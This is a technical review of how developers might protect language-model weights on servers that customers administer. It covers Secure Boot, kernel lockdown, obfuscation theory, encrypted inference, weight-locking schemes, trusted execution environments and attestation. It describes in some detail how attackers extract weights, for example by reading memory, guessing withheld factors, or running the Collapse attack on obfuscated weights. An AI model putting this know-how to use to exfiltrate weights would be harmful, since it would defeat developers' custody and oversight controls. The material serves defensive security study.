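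Once Linux is running, the kernel lockdown feature restricts the administrator further. According to the Linux man-pages' *kernel_lockdown(7)*, the administrator can no longer read or change the kernel's memory through special files, load an unsigned module, or switch to an unsigned kernel without restarting the machine. Lockdown also blocks several ways of controlling devices directly, since a device can read or alter memory, and forbids unencrypted hibernation, which would save the contents of memory to disk. On PCs and Arm machines with suitable firmware, Linux enables lockdown automatically when it starts under Secure Boot.

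Kernel lockdown protects the kernel, but the weights are usually in the memory of an ordinary program. The manual page does not list inspecting another program's memory among the actions that lockdown blocks. Thistle therefore needs a separate setting to stop debuggers from attaching to other programs.

Thistle also requires a verified disk. The developer computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each block on a read-only disk volume, combines the hashes into a tree, and signs or otherwise protects the single value at the top. The kernel recomputes the hashes as it reads the disk. If an administrator has changed a program or policy file on that volume, the hashes do not match and the read fails.

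Each measure leaves an opening that depends on signatures, hardware or flaws in approved software.

| Administrator's power | What lockdown does about it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Change the policy | Keeps the policy on a verified disk and fixes it at start-up | Whoever can approve a new disk image can approve a new policy |
| Replace the monitor | Accepts only signed kernels and modules | A flaw in any signed kernel or module |
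| Read memory after decryption | Restricts access to kernel memory and blocks debuggers | Physical access, and devices that read memory directly |
| Run the system on a hypervisor | Starts only software on the allow list | Any hypervisor that the allow list accepts |

The last row matters on ordinary servers because their allow lists usually accept standard Linux distributions, which can act as hypervisors. To exclude this, a developer needs a much shorter allow list and has to control changes to it.

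### Who holds the keys

Secure Boot has a hierarchy of keys. The Platform Key at the top authorises changes to the Key Exchange Keys, which authorise changes to the allow and deny lists. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* explains that the hardware manufacturer typically owns the Platform Key, while Microsoft and the manufacturer manage the certificates below it. An AI developer that only supplies a model holds none of these keys.

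The owner can usually take over the hierarchy. NSA's *UEFI Lockdown* (2018) describes replacing the keys that come with a machine, for organisations that want more in-house control. NSA's *UEFI Secure Boot Customization* (2020) advises administrators who have compatibility problems to customise Secure Boot instead of disabling it, and notes that they may then have to sign their own start-up programs and drivers. A business that owns its servers can therefore either customise Secure Boot or disable it. NSA's announcement of its newer guidance (2025) describes Secure Boot as restricting a machine to start-up software that the device's owner trusts. This helps a host keep out intruders or limit its own staff, but it does not protect the developer from the owner.

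Owners sometimes have innocent reasons to switch Secure Boot off. A certificate that Microsoft used to sign start-up media was due to expire in June 2026, so some installation disks might not start on new machines. The documentation for fwupd, a tool that distributes firmware updates on Linux, gave disabling Secure Boot as the workaround, with a warning that people who care about security would probably dislike it. A developer therefore can't infer from disabled Secure Boot alone that a customer is trying to steal the weights.

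NSA's *UEFI Defensive Practices Guidance* notes that the firmware vendor controls the first two phases of the start-up process and the device owner has no influence on them. A manufacturer can use this control to build a machine that accepts only the manufacturer's keys, as Apple does with the iPhone. To use this approach, the developer must be the manufacturer or have an agreement with it.

On other machines, the developer can let the host change the settings but withhold the decryption key if it does. A Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip, records how the machine started. NSA notes that this record includes the Secure Boot certificates and hashes. The developer can have the chip release the key only if the record matches an approved configuration. A host that disables Secure Boot or installs its own certificates can still start the machine, but cannot use that chip to decrypt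 the weights. This arrangement works only if the approved software has no exploitable flaw and the host cannot interfere with the hardware.

Windows offers a stronger separation inside a running machine. A hypervisor prevents the main Windows kernel from accessing the memory of a small Secure Kernel and of selected protected programs. In October 2024, Microsoft added the Secure Kernel and these programs to the list of boundaries whose flaws it intends to repair. An administrator who has taken over the main kernel should therefore be unable to read a protected program's memory. But the protection has to be on when the weights arrive, and Microsoft says in its criteria for such repairs that administrators can disable security features. Before sending the key, the developer therefore needs evidence from the machine that the protection is on.

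### Obfuscation

Cryptographers have looked for ways to run a program without revealing its contents, even though a processor seems to need a model's weights in plaintext to multiply by them. Program obfuscation rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but nobody can understand how it works. An obfuscated language model would answer questions without revealing its weights, even to someone who could watch every step of the computation.

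*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001; full version 2010) proves that no method can turn every program into a "virtual black box". Someone who has a virtual black box can efficiently compute from it only what they could also compute by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. If a language model met this standard, having the file would reveal no more than using the model over the internet.

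The core of the proof uses two small programs. The first returns a secret number β when it receives another secret number α, and returns 0 for every other input. The second takes a program as its input, runs that program on α, and returns 1 if the result is β. Someone who has obfuscated copies of both can feed the first to the second and get 1, which shows that the first program does not always return 0. If they could only send inputs to the two programs, they would have almost no chance of guessing α, so they couldn't distinguish the first program from one that always returns 0.

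The test requires only working copies of the programs, and obfuscated copies must still work, however scrambled their code. Barak and colleagues combine the two programs into one and strengthen the result. They construct a family of programs whose original code anyone can efficiently recover from any working version, though queries alone reveal almost nothing about it. The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Most cryptography depends on the same assumption.

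The theorem rules out an obfuscator that works for every program, even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time or the obfuscated program occasionally gives a wrong output. Under further common assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers, it also rules out an obfuscator that works for every program in a restricted class, constant-depth threshold circuits, which resemble simple neural networks with a fixed number of layers. But the programs in the proof are contrived, as the paper acknowledges. The theorem leaves open whether a particular useful program, such as a trained language model, can be obfuscated.

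The same paper proposes a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, nobody should be able to tell efficiently which of them was obfuscated. This definition doesn't directly guarantee that a particular secret stays hidden, but the paper proves that an efficient obfuscator of this kind would hide the differences between programs essentially as well as any other obfuscator could. The constructions cryptographers have since proposed are far too slow for a program as large as a language model.

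Even perfect obfuscation would not stop the host from copying the obfuscated program to another machine and running it there without learning the weights. The host would have trouble modifying the model or training it further, but could stop paying for it. Copy protection therefore also needs a way to make the program useless without the developer's permission.

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) studies this combination. The simplest approach is to wrap the model in a licence check, so that it answers only when the user supplies a valid token. Someone who holds the file can find the check, remove it and recover the original model. *OML* therefore aims for a check so entangled with the model's calculations that removing it destroys the model. The user sends the owner a cryptographic digest of each question, not the question itself, and receives a token that works only for that question.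 Without the token, the model gives poor answers.

The paper proves that such a scheme exists if indistinguishability obfuscation exists for the relevant class of models and nobody can forge the tokens. A copied file would then be of little use, but the host would have to contact the owner for every question, which an air-gapped customer could not do.

Cheng and colleagues also prove a limit that applies however well the owner hides the weights. Every authorised answer helps an attacker train an imitation. Under the theorem's assumptions, a sufficient number of answers is

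N ≥ C × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where d measures how varied the possible models are, ε is the acceptable average squared error, δ is the chance of failure and C is a constant. Halving the acceptable error quadruples the number of answers. The formula assumes that the attacker can find the model that best fits those answers, and does not count the computing time this takes. For a large language model, that time could be a greater obstacle than collecting the answers.

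OML 1.0, a practical system, does not prevent copying. It gives a model fingerprints, which are prearranged answers to secret questions, so that the owner can recognise a copy in use and impose a financial penalty. Changing some of the model's answers has a theoretical advantage over hiding a mark in the code, because Barak and colleagues show that an indistinguishability obfuscator could remove marks that leave a program's outputs unchanged.

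### White-box cryptography

White-box cryptography tries to hide only a key. The designer builds the key into a decryption program's tables and operations, so that someone who can read the whole program and watch it run still can't extract the key. The idea is as old as public-key encryption. Barak and colleagues quote Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who suggested creating a public key by making an encryption program too confusing to reverse.

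The impossibility result also covers part of white-box cryptography. Barak and colleagues construct encryption schemes for which anyone can compute the secret key from any program that encrypts with it. These schemes are also contrived, so they do not show that hiding the key of a standard cipher is impossible. However, cryptanalysts have recovered the keys from many published white-box designs.

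Even a secure white-box design would not protect the weights. The host could copy the decryption program together with the encrypted file and run both on another machine. It could also let the program decrypt the weights and then read them from memory, without learning the key. White-box cryptography can make the key harder to steal, which helps if the same key protects many customers' files, but the inference program still receives the weights in plaintext.

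### Computing on encrypted weights

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The result is also encrypted, so only someone with the key can read it. The claim that computation needs plaintext would be false for weights encrypted this way.

Most research on encrypted inference aims to protect the user's question rather than the model's weights. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a user encrypts a question and sends it to a server that holds the weights in plaintext. The server computes an encrypted answer and returns it for the user to decrypt. This protects the user from the company that runs the model. On a customer's own machine, it would protect the user rather than the developer, because the host would hold the weights in plaintext.

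Even in this arrangement, encrypted computation is slow and needs a lot of memory. Cerium, which runs on several Nvidia accelerators, takes 43 seconds to produce the first piece of an answer from Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Without encryption, a model of this size usually begins to answer within a second. Cerium takes about 8 seconds to run BERT-Base, a much older and smaller language model. Without compression, the encrypted computation for Llama3-8B would need 112 TB of memory, about 7,000 times the 16 GB that the weights occupy at 16 bits each. Jayashankar and colleagues reduce this about 100-fold, to a little over 1 TB.

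Encrypting the weights as well would require more storage and computation. Each encrypted value consists of two large polynomials, whereas an encoded plaintext value needs only one, so the encrypted weights would take up about twice as much space before compression. Cerium's compression would not work on them, because it exploits regular patterns in the way the system encodes plaintext weights, and encryption would destroy those patterns. Multiplying two encrypted values also takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted value by a plaintext one.

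Even with faster hardware, someone would still have to decrypt the answers. If the developer encrypts the weights with its own key, the answers are encrypted under that key too. In the basic scheme, a host with the key could read its answers but could also decrypt the weights. If the developer keeps the key, the host has to send it every answer for decryption, and the developer must check that a dishonest host has not sent part of the encrypted weights instead. Homomorphic encryption does not by itself prove that the host ran the right computation, so the developer would need a separate way to check this. This arrangement might protect the weights, but customers could not run the model offline, which is why some of them host it themselves.

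### Cost, delay and detection

The plaintext argument therefore holds with current methods for an ordinary server that the host fully administers, so software interception alone cannot make extraction impossible there. But the argument does not cover the cost of extraction. A host may need specialists to find the weights in memory, identify their format and reassemble them into a working model. If that costs more than the licence or than training a comparable model, a host that only wants to save money has no reason to try.

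Delay can also be enough. A protection that takes a skilled team a year to defeat may suit a developer that replaces its model every six months, but not one whose weights would remain dangerous in the wrong hands for more than a year. Extraction may also leave traces, such as an unexpected restart, a changed setting or a gap in the machine's reports to the developer. A bank with a contract and a reputation to protect may fear discovery more than a state agency would. An employee with administrative access may fear it too, even if the employer could easily take a copy.

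Tests can help to estimate these costs, but a successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. Anderson questioned the value of "tiger teams", groups that test a system by trying to break into it. The results depend heavily on the team's skill, and a failed attempt leaves the system's security unknown. A successful attack on protected weights shows that extraction costs no more than the attackers spent. If the attackers fail, a more skilled or better-funded team might still succeed.

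## Laboratory tests of software-only protection for weights

Several research groups have tried to measure how hard software can make it to extract weights. Some encrypt the weight file or scatter the weights around the accelerator's memory. Others alter the weights so that a copy is useless without a secret. The results depend heavily on what each group allowed its attacker to see and do.

### Encrypting the file piece by piece

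A model file stores its weights as tensors, blocks of numbers that typically each hold one weight matrix. *CryptoTensors* describes a file format that encrypts each tensor with its own random key. It then encrypts those keys with a master key and stores them in the file's header, along with the developer's access rules and a digital signature. The names and sizes of the tensors remain readable, so a program can find one tensor without decrypting the others.

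When a program on the host's machine opens the file, it follows these steps:

1. It checks the signature to make sure that nobody has altered the header.
2. It checks a local rule, which might require a particular device.
3. It sends the header and measurements of the machine to a key broker, a server that holds the master key.
4. The broker checks the header and a second rule, then returns the master key.
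5. The program decrypts each tensor when the model first needs it and keeps the plaintext in memory for later use.

The host can edit the program that checks the local rule, so the rule works only if the host cooperates. The broker's rule is stronger because the broker can withhold the key. But the broker relies on measurements that the machine itself sends, which a dishonest host could falsify unless the hardware signs them.

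*CryptoTensors* assumes an attacker who has the complete file and any analysis tools, but no keys. It also assumes that the broker is trustworthy, and it leaves key distribution out of scope. Against this attacker, the protection is as strong as AES-256, a standard cipher that nobody is known to have broken. The paper reports measurements of speed and memory but no attack tests.

Encryption raised the loading time of a 32-billion-weight model from 7.6 to 111.9 seconds in vLLM, a popular inference program. Decryption took only 13.5 per cent of the loading time for a sample tensor and copying data took most of the rest, so a better implementation could probably load the model much faster. Encryption barely affected the speed of text generation, because vLLM was using decrypted weights by then.

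The format also lets developers encrypt only some tensors. Encrypting a tenth of them added about 5 per cent to the time to save an 8-billion-weight model. *CryptoTensors* suggests encrypting only the proprietary or fine-tuned parts (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a new purpose). But if the developer started from an open-weight model, an attacker could replace the encrypted tensors with that model's public weights. The paper does not test how well the resulting model would work.

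### Scattering weights in the accelerator's memory

*CloakLM* addresses the case of a company that rents accelerators in somebody else's data centre. The company controls the operating system and inference server on its rented machine, but not the wiring or the neighbouring machines. An attacker might copy the accelerator's memory from another machine, reach it from another customer's accelerator on the same internal network, or attach a recording device to the connection that carries the weights. In each case the attacker gets raw bytes with no record of which tensor they belong to.

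Attackers normally do not need the map, because inference software keeps each tensor in one continuous block of memory and loads the model's layers in order. CloakLM disrupts this pattern in three ways.

- **Traffic shaping:** The server sends harmless extra data over the connection between main memory and the accelerator. This adds noise to any recording and leaves less capacity for an attacker who copies weights over the same connection.
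- **Weight shuffling:** The server loads the layers in random order and gives them random addresses, so a recording no longer reveals their sequence.
- **Page remapping:** The accelerator divides its memory into pages of 2 MB. CloakLM scatters each tensor across randomly chosen pages and can repeat the shuffle while the model runs. The inference program keeps using the same virtual addresses, which the system translates into the new physical locations.

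The first test used TunnelS, a published attack that copies an accelerator's memory through a modified driver on another machine. The researchers grouped neighbouring pages into segments and tried different orders until the model gave a known correct answer. They assumed the attacker knew the architecture. They rebuilt up to 11 GB of a Llama model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 MB in that time with it.

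A 64 MB model fills 32 pages, which have about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders, so it isn't surprising that trial and error failed. But each page still holds about a million plaintext 16-bit weights, which an attacker could compare with the weights of a related public model. The test did not include this attack. The standard in *CloakLM* is that rebuilding a model should cost more than training an equivalent one, and an eight-hour attempt with one method cannot establish that.

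The second test imitated Hermes, an attack that rebuilds a model from recorded traffic. The researchers did not have the recording hardware, so they logged the transfers in software and generated the traffic that the hardware would have captured. Their target was a small network that sorts inputs into two classes. Weight shuffling reduced the rebuilt network's accuracy from about 90 per cent to about 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

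CloakLM did not measurably slow answers when it reshuffled pages only once every 1,000 to 1,500 steps. Each shuffle took about 1.5 seconds per accelerator. The extra traffic added roughly one second of loading time per gigabyte and increased the time to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. This delay might help a company notice an intruder, but it would hardly matter to a host with months of access.

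*CloakLM* describes its goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". Its threat model excludes attackers who control the serving machine's operating system, hypervisor or firmware, because they could read the page map and undo the shuffle. Any customer who administers the server has this control, so CloakLM would be more useful where someone else administers it, as in the AWS arrangement.

### Locks inside the model

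A developer can also alter the weights so that the model gives useless answers without a key. Someone who steals the altered weights without the key then has to repair the model, even if no other software protects it.

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents AdaLoc, a method that locks a model by using some of its own weights as the key. A small share of a network's weights often has a large effect on its output. The developer finds such a group, records each weight's position and value as the key, and sets those weights to zero in the file. Writing the recorded values back to their positions restores the model.

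Some developers of earlier locks trained a model to work only on inputs altered by a secret procedure, and others hid a key among the model's weights. Wang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can accidentally undo these locks. In their comparison, models with earlier locks reached 76 to 93 per cent accuracy without the key after an update. AdaLoc avoids this by changing only the weights that serve as the key during an update, so the developer can send customers a new key instead of a new model.

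After such updates, an AdaLoc model without its key scored 1.02 per cent on CIFAR-100, a 100-class image classification test where random guessing scores 1 per cent. With the key, AdaLoc models were at least as accurate as models whose weights had all been free to change. Wang and colleagues tested three image networks and three language networks, including ResNet-152 and BERT. All six are far smaller than current chatbots, and none is designed to write long answers.

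A thief can deliberately try to remove a lock that a developer could remove by accident. Wang and colleagues assume the thief has the locked weights, knows the architecture, and can retrain the model with a limited amount of suitable data. They argue that reconstructing the missing weights is computationally infeasible, citing an estimate of millions of years on a supercomputer. But the thief only needs values that work, which can differ from the originals, and a related public model may supply a good starting point.

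NNSplitter, an older lock, alters about 0.002 per cent of a model's weights and keeps the original values in a trusted execution environment (TEE). In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) used a public model and no more than 1 per cent of the training data to attack this method of altering weights. The attack raised average accuracy from 39.6 per cent with the altered weights to 90.5 per cent, close to the 91.1 per cent obtained with the real weights. The researchers did not test AdaLoc.

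*A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method for locking a model, called KeyObf. The developer multiplies the weights in one layer by a number such as 0.25. A later step must multiply by 4 to correct the result. KeyObf splits this correction into two factors, such as 0.2 and 20. It stores 0.2 in the model and keeps 20 secret. Each customer receives a personal key and a credential file, which contains the secret factors encrypted under that key.

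Song and colleagues tested KeyObf on six image networks using CIFAR-100. With valid credentials, the protected networks averaged 71.38 per cent accuracy, against 71.39 per cent for the original networks. Without valid credentials, the program did not run. When the researchers bypassed the credential check, as a host could, the networks gave invalid output because the secret factors were missing. Average running time rose from 209 to 391 milliseconds, almost entirely because of KeyObf's other obfuscation.

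The researchers also tried to guess the secret factors of one network, ResNet56, using 100 labelled images and at most 2,000 guesses per attempt. When the whole network shared one factor, a systematic search found a working value after 53 guesses. With ten factors, all three attempts succeeded. With 22, only one of three did, and with 44 or more, none did. With 352 factors, the recovered network's accuracy was 1.9 per cent.

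The result for 352 factors may overstate the protection. The factors are spread over ten places in the network, and at each place, multiplying any stored factor by its paired secret factor gives the same number. An attacker who can read the stored factors therefore needs to find only ten numbers, one for each place. Song and colleagues' search did not use this relationship. In a separate test, a tool that observes a running program extracted 48.9 per cent of the model's weights, with or without the key mechanism. Song and colleagues do not report whether these included the stored factors.

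A lock gives much less protection once an authorised host holds the key. With AdaLoc, the host's program must write the missing weights back into the model before running it. The host can then copy the complete model from memory, which is consistent with the plaintext argument. Wang and colleagues assume that trusted hardware stores and releases the key, and don't consider attacks on that hardware.

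KeyObf gives every customer a different key, but each key decrypts the same 352 secret factors. At eight bytes each, the factors take up less than 3 KB. A customer who captures them can pass them to anyone who has the model file, and they will still work after that customer's key is cancelled. Song and colleagues assume that authorised customers may study the model but will not share their keys or credentials. They leave revoking keys and protecting the factors on the customer's machine to future work.

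### Obfuscating weights for an untrusted processor

Some designs keep the secret that unlocks the weights inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and never give it to the host. The TEEs in ordinary phones and computers are too small and slow to run a whole language model, so the TEE does the lighter work and sends the large matrix multiplications to an ordinary graphics processor. It obfuscates the weights before sending them and corrects the results that come back.

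For an input X and real weights W, the processor receives obfuscated weights W̃ and calculates XW̃. The TEE then uses its secret to turn this result into XW. This correction must take little computation. Adding an independent random number to every weight would hide W well, but removing the effect of those numbers would take the TEE as much computation as the original multiplication.

Zhou and colleagues analysed seven published schemes and found that their changes to the weights all use one or more of four inexpensive operations:

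- rearranging the columns of the weight matrix (Π)
- multiplying each column by a secret number (D)
- changing a small share of the individual weights (S)
- adding a matrix whose columns are all combinations of a few secret columns (L).

They proved that any efficient combination of these operations can take the form

W̃ = (W + S + L) D Π

This allowed them to attack the whole family at once. They called the attack Collapse.

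Collapse works because the four operations leave too much of each column's direction intact. Multiplying the column (3, 4) by 2 gives (6, 8), which is longer but points the same way. Rearranging columns changes only their positions, and altering a few weights in a long column barely turns it. The added matrix disturbs only a few directions. Developers often make on-device models by fine-tuning a public model, so the secret columns still point in nearly the same directions as the public ones. An attacker can use this similarity to identify the secret columns.

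Zhou and colleagues tested an attacker who owns the device and controls everything outside the trusted execution environment (TEE). The attacker also knows the public model, sees several obfuscated versions of the same weights, and has at most 1 per cent of the original training data. The tests covered ten combinations of models and classification tasks.

| What the attacker used | Average accuracy |
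|---|---|
| The real weights | 91.1% |
| Weights recovered by Collapse from all four operations combined | 90.0% |
| A public model fine-tuned on the same small sample | 62.5% |
| The obfuscated weights without recovery | 39.7% |

They also tested the transformations from five individual schemes: NNSplitter, LoRO, TSQP, TransLinkGuard and ArrowCloak. Average accuracy after recovery was between 90.3 and 90.6 per cent for all five.

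The largest model in these tests had about 1.5 billion weights, and every task was classification. The main results come from a single run of each combination, though chance is unlikely to explain such large differences. A more important limit is that the attack depends on a public model related to the secret one. Zhou and colleagues did not test the case where a developer trains its model from scratch and publishes nothing similar, so that the attacker lacks the reference that Collapse uses in its last stage.

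Some schemes change their secrets regularly to limit how much an attacker can learn about any one version. Collapse exploits these changes by comparing several obfuscated versions of the same weights, which helps to separate the weights from the masks. Zhou and colleagues conclude that more frequent changes can make extraction easier.

Two of the broken schemes, ArrowCloak and LoRO, were designed in response to earlier attacks, and Collapse recovered the weights from both. ArrowCloak's designers had broken schemes that rearranged and scaled columns, so they added a mask to those operations. LoRO's designers had attacked several earlier methods before proposing their own mask.

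Zhou and colleagues propose another repair, which mixes columns with one another and rows with one another. Against this version, Collapse reached an average accuracy of 62.2 per cent, about the same as fine-tuning the public model without the obfuscated weights. But they did not adapt the attack to the repair, and they do not claim that the repair is secure in general. On an image model, Collapse scored 53.4 per cent, compared with 68.4 per cent for fine-tuning the public model alone. An attacker could have done better by ignoring the obfuscated weights, so the lower score does not indicate extra protection.

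The repaired scheme is also slow in its current form. Its prototype took 903 milliseconds to process one of the 12 blocks in BERT-Base. The graphics processor spent less than 5 milliseconds of that on the multiplications, and the rest went to obfuscating the weights, moving data and correcting results. ArrowCloak took 923 milliseconds. Both are research prototypes written partly in Python, so a commercial version could be considerably faster.

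### How the test attackers compare with an administrator

Apart from the study of obfuscated weights, these tests assume an attacker weaker than a customer who administers the machine and is allowed to run the model. In the tests by *CryptoTensors* and Wang and colleagues, the attacker lacks the key that the customer's machine would receive. *CloakLM* assumes the attacker has no access to the operating system. Song and colleagues test an attacker closer to this customer, who can bypass the authorisation check but lacks the secret factors that an authorised program would have in memory.

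The results are still useful for a developer worried about a stolen disk, a leaked download or an intruder with few privileges. They do not show how long a customer with administrative access would need to extract the weights. Estimating that would require a test in which skilled attackers receive a working installation, valid credentials and an administrator's account.

Zhou and colleagues gave the attacker control of the operating system, and the obfuscation failed to protect small models related to public ones. This is evidence only against the schemes tested, but it makes success against a weaker attacker a poor reason to trust a scheme on a customer's server.

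| System | Protection | Attacker in the test | Main result | Attackers excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CryptoTensors* | Encrypts each tensor; a broker releases the master key | Has the file but no keys | No attack test; loading a 32-billion-weight model took 111.9 seconds instead of 7.6 | Anyone who obtains the keys or compromises the broker |
| *CloakLM* | Adds traffic, shuffles layers and scatters memory pages | Copies accelerator memory or records traffic from outside the serving software | Rebuilding failed at 64 MB within eight hours, against 11 GB without protection | Anyone who controls the operating system, hypervisor or firmware |
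| AdaLoc (Wang and colleagues) | Removes influential weights and uses them as the key | Has the locked weights and limited data for retraining | 1.02% accuracy on CIFAR-100 without the key | Anyone who takes the key from trusted hardware |
| KeyObf (Song and colleagues) | Withholds factors needed to correct the calculation | Has the model and bypasses the authorisation check, but lacks the factors | Guessing worked with ten factors and failed with 44 or more; a tool extracted 48.9% of weights | Authorised customers who share their keys or credentials |
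| Five obfuscation schemes (Zhou and colleagues) | Obfuscate weights before an untrusted processor uses them | Controls the device outside the TEE and knows a related public model | Recovered models averaged 90.3–90.6% accuracy, against 91.1% with the real weights | Anyone who breaks into the TEE |

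## Hardware that shuts the administrator out: designs, measurements and attacks

The plaintext argument depends on the host controlling some place where the decrypted weights exist. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to block the host's software from accessing the decrypted weights anywhere they exist, and the developer sends the decryption key only to approved software running inside it. But the host still has physical access to the machine, and in 2025 two university teams broke this kind of protection with equipment costing between 50 euros and 1,000 dollars.

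### From closed memory to a released key

Among the TEEs in server processors, Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found TDX considerably easier to work with than SGX because complex AI software runs inside it on standard Linux. But the developer has to trust everything in the virtual machine, which makes it harder to satisfy Anderson's condition that a reference monitor be small enough to verify. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design that reduces the trusted code by running a stripped-down operating system inside the virtual machine.

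In a typical design, the weights become usable in seven steps:

1. The host starts a virtual machine from an image that the developer has approved. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the host's hypervisor never holds.
2. The processor computes a measurement, a hash of the software it loads.
3. The software in the virtual machine asks a key broker for the key to the weights. The broker, which runs elsewhere, replies with a random number that it will accept only once.
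4. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and the random number. This is attestation. If the model needs an accelerator, the accelerator signs a report too, using a private key that the manufacturer fused into the chip.
5. The broker checks that the signatures lead back to the chips' makers and that the measurement is on the developer's list.
6. The broker encrypts the key to the weights so that only this virtual machine can read it.
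7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its closed memory and sends them to the accelerator over an encrypted connection.

If the host alters the approved software, the measurement changes and the broker withholds the key. The broker in *CryptoTensors* relied on measurements that a dishonest host could falsify. To falsify them with a TEE, the host would have to forge the processor's signature. The host can also run any kernel outside the closed memory, whereas platform lockdown has to control the host's own kernel.

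The table compares the powers of an administrator on an ordinary server with what is left of them when a TEE works as intended.

| Administrator's power | Effect of the TEE |
|---|---|
| Copy the weight file from disk | The copy is ciphertext, and the broker holds the key |
| Replace the inference program or its checks | The measurement changes, so the broker withholds the key |
| Read the program's memory or attach a debugger | The processor blocks access |
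| Run the system on a hypervisor | The hypervisor sees only encrypted memory |
| Stop the model or refuse to start it | Unchanged |
| Exploit a bug in the approved software | Unchanged |
| Infer secrets from timing and other side effects | Reduced on some processors, but still possible |
| Open the server and attach equipment to its memory | Outside the protection that Intel and AMD promise |

The customer must also have no administrator account inside the virtual machine, or the first four rows would give the developer no protection. The customer's engineers can therefore restart the model but cannot look inside it when it fails, and the customer has to give its confidential records to a program that it cannot inspect while it runs. Nvidia acknowledges that this second problem also affects the machine's operator, who cannot assume that a model owner's software is harmless.

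Of the remaining powers, stopping the model interrupts the customer's service but doesn't reveal any weights. A bug in the inference program is more serious, because attestation proves only that the approved program is running, not that it is free of bugs. Side effects are another recognised gap. The SNPeek toolkit measures how much a malicious hypervisor can learn from them on AMD's processors. In its *SNPeek* notice, AMD classes the techniques as known and out of scope, but points to features on its newer Zen 5 processors that address some of them.

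### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 Opaque, a company that sells confidential computing, published an open standard for this exchange called the Weight Custody Manifest. It is a file that identifies a set of encrypted weights and lists the conditions for unlocking them, including the approved measurements and the kind of hardware evidence required. Both the developer and a custodian sign it. The custodian runs the key broker, and the developer could give that role to a third party that the customer also trusts.

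The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an article by Opaque's Imran Siddique, explains how the standard handles a dishonest host that requests the key to the weights from an ordinary machine and forwards a genuine report from a protected one. The protected software first creates a temporary pair of encryption keys, and the signed report includes the public one. The broker encrypts the key to the weights with that public key, so the host receives a message that only the protected machine can open.

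The standard also lets the developer withdraw permission. The protected software must renew its authorisation at set intervals, and must stop answering and erase its key if the authorisation lapses. This restores some of the control that Shevlane thought developers would lose on local machines. Withdrawing permission this way requires a clock that the host cannot turn back and some assurance that the software has erased the key from memory. An air-gapped customer cannot contact an outside broker, so someone would have to run one on the customer's site.

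According to Pogorelec, Opaque reports running the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The company's own account shows that the protocol can work with real chips, but the cloud machines were run by large providers with no evident wish to steal the weights.

The public demonstration is much more limited. It loads no weights and uses no TEE, and it runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process with made-up hardware evidence and a placeholder key. In Siddique's run, the broker released the key when the program presented the approved measurement and refused when the measurement differed.

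Opaque also supplies 91 conformance checks for testing whether an implementation follows the standard, with 32 at the first level, 37 at the second, 12 at the third and 10 at the fourth. They cover signatures on the manifest, the decision to release a key, custody while the model runs, and the lineage of models derived from the original. Opaque's own code passes all 91. However, the checks use invented certificates in place of the chipmakers' and skip the cryptographic verification of accelerators, so passing them shows only that the code's logic works as written. A developer would still have to test the machine it plans to use.

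Two limits would remain even with perfect code and real hardware. Attestation confirms that the inference program is the approved one, but if that program has a function that exports the weights, the function will still work. Lampson's confinement problem therefore applies inside the TEE, and the developer has to review the program for ways it could leak the weights. The broker also cannot distinguish a genuine chip's signature from one made with a key extracted from a chip. Pogorelec notes that Opaque acknowledges this and refers readers to the research on physical attacks.

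### What Nvidia's accelerators encrypt

A TEE on the central processor is not enough to protect a large model's weights, because they have to be moved to an accelerator and stay there. Nvidia extended the protected area to its accelerators with the Hopper generation (which includes the H100) and developed it further in Blackwell (which includes the B200 and B300).

Asad and Grunseid (2026) report in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the processor and accelerator in a Blackwell system encrypt the data they exchange, including the weights when the model loads. They also encrypt the commands that start each piece of work. If the model runs on several accelerators, those encrypt the traffic between them. On the H100, however, Chrapek and colleagues found that the direct links between accelerators were unprotected, so secure traffic had to take a slower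 route through the host.

Sources disagree about whether the accelerator encrypts its own memory, where the weights spend nearly all their time. Asad and Grunseid write that the weights stay encrypted there. Chrapek and colleagues report that Blackwell encrypts its memory but the H100 does not, though they could not obtain a Blackwell system to test. *CloakLM* and *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) describe both generations as storing the weights in plaintext and blocking unauthorised access to the memory.

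The second account is better supported. Asad and Grunseid studied speed and said they took the security properties as given, whereas Yin and Wang cite an analysis of the architecture and have measurements that fit it. With protection switched on, their B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed and reached 91 per cent in a memory test. *CloakLM* also gives an engineering reason for plaintext: the accelerator reads the weights for every piece of text it produces, and decrypting them each time would slow it down too much. None of this is conclusive, because very fast encryption hardware could give similar timings.

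If the weights are in plaintext, their safety depends on the accelerator's access rules and on how hard it is to tap its memory. Tapping a data-centre accelerator's memory is harder than tapping a server's main memory because the memory chips share a sealed package with the processor, so an attacker cannot insert a device into a socket between them.

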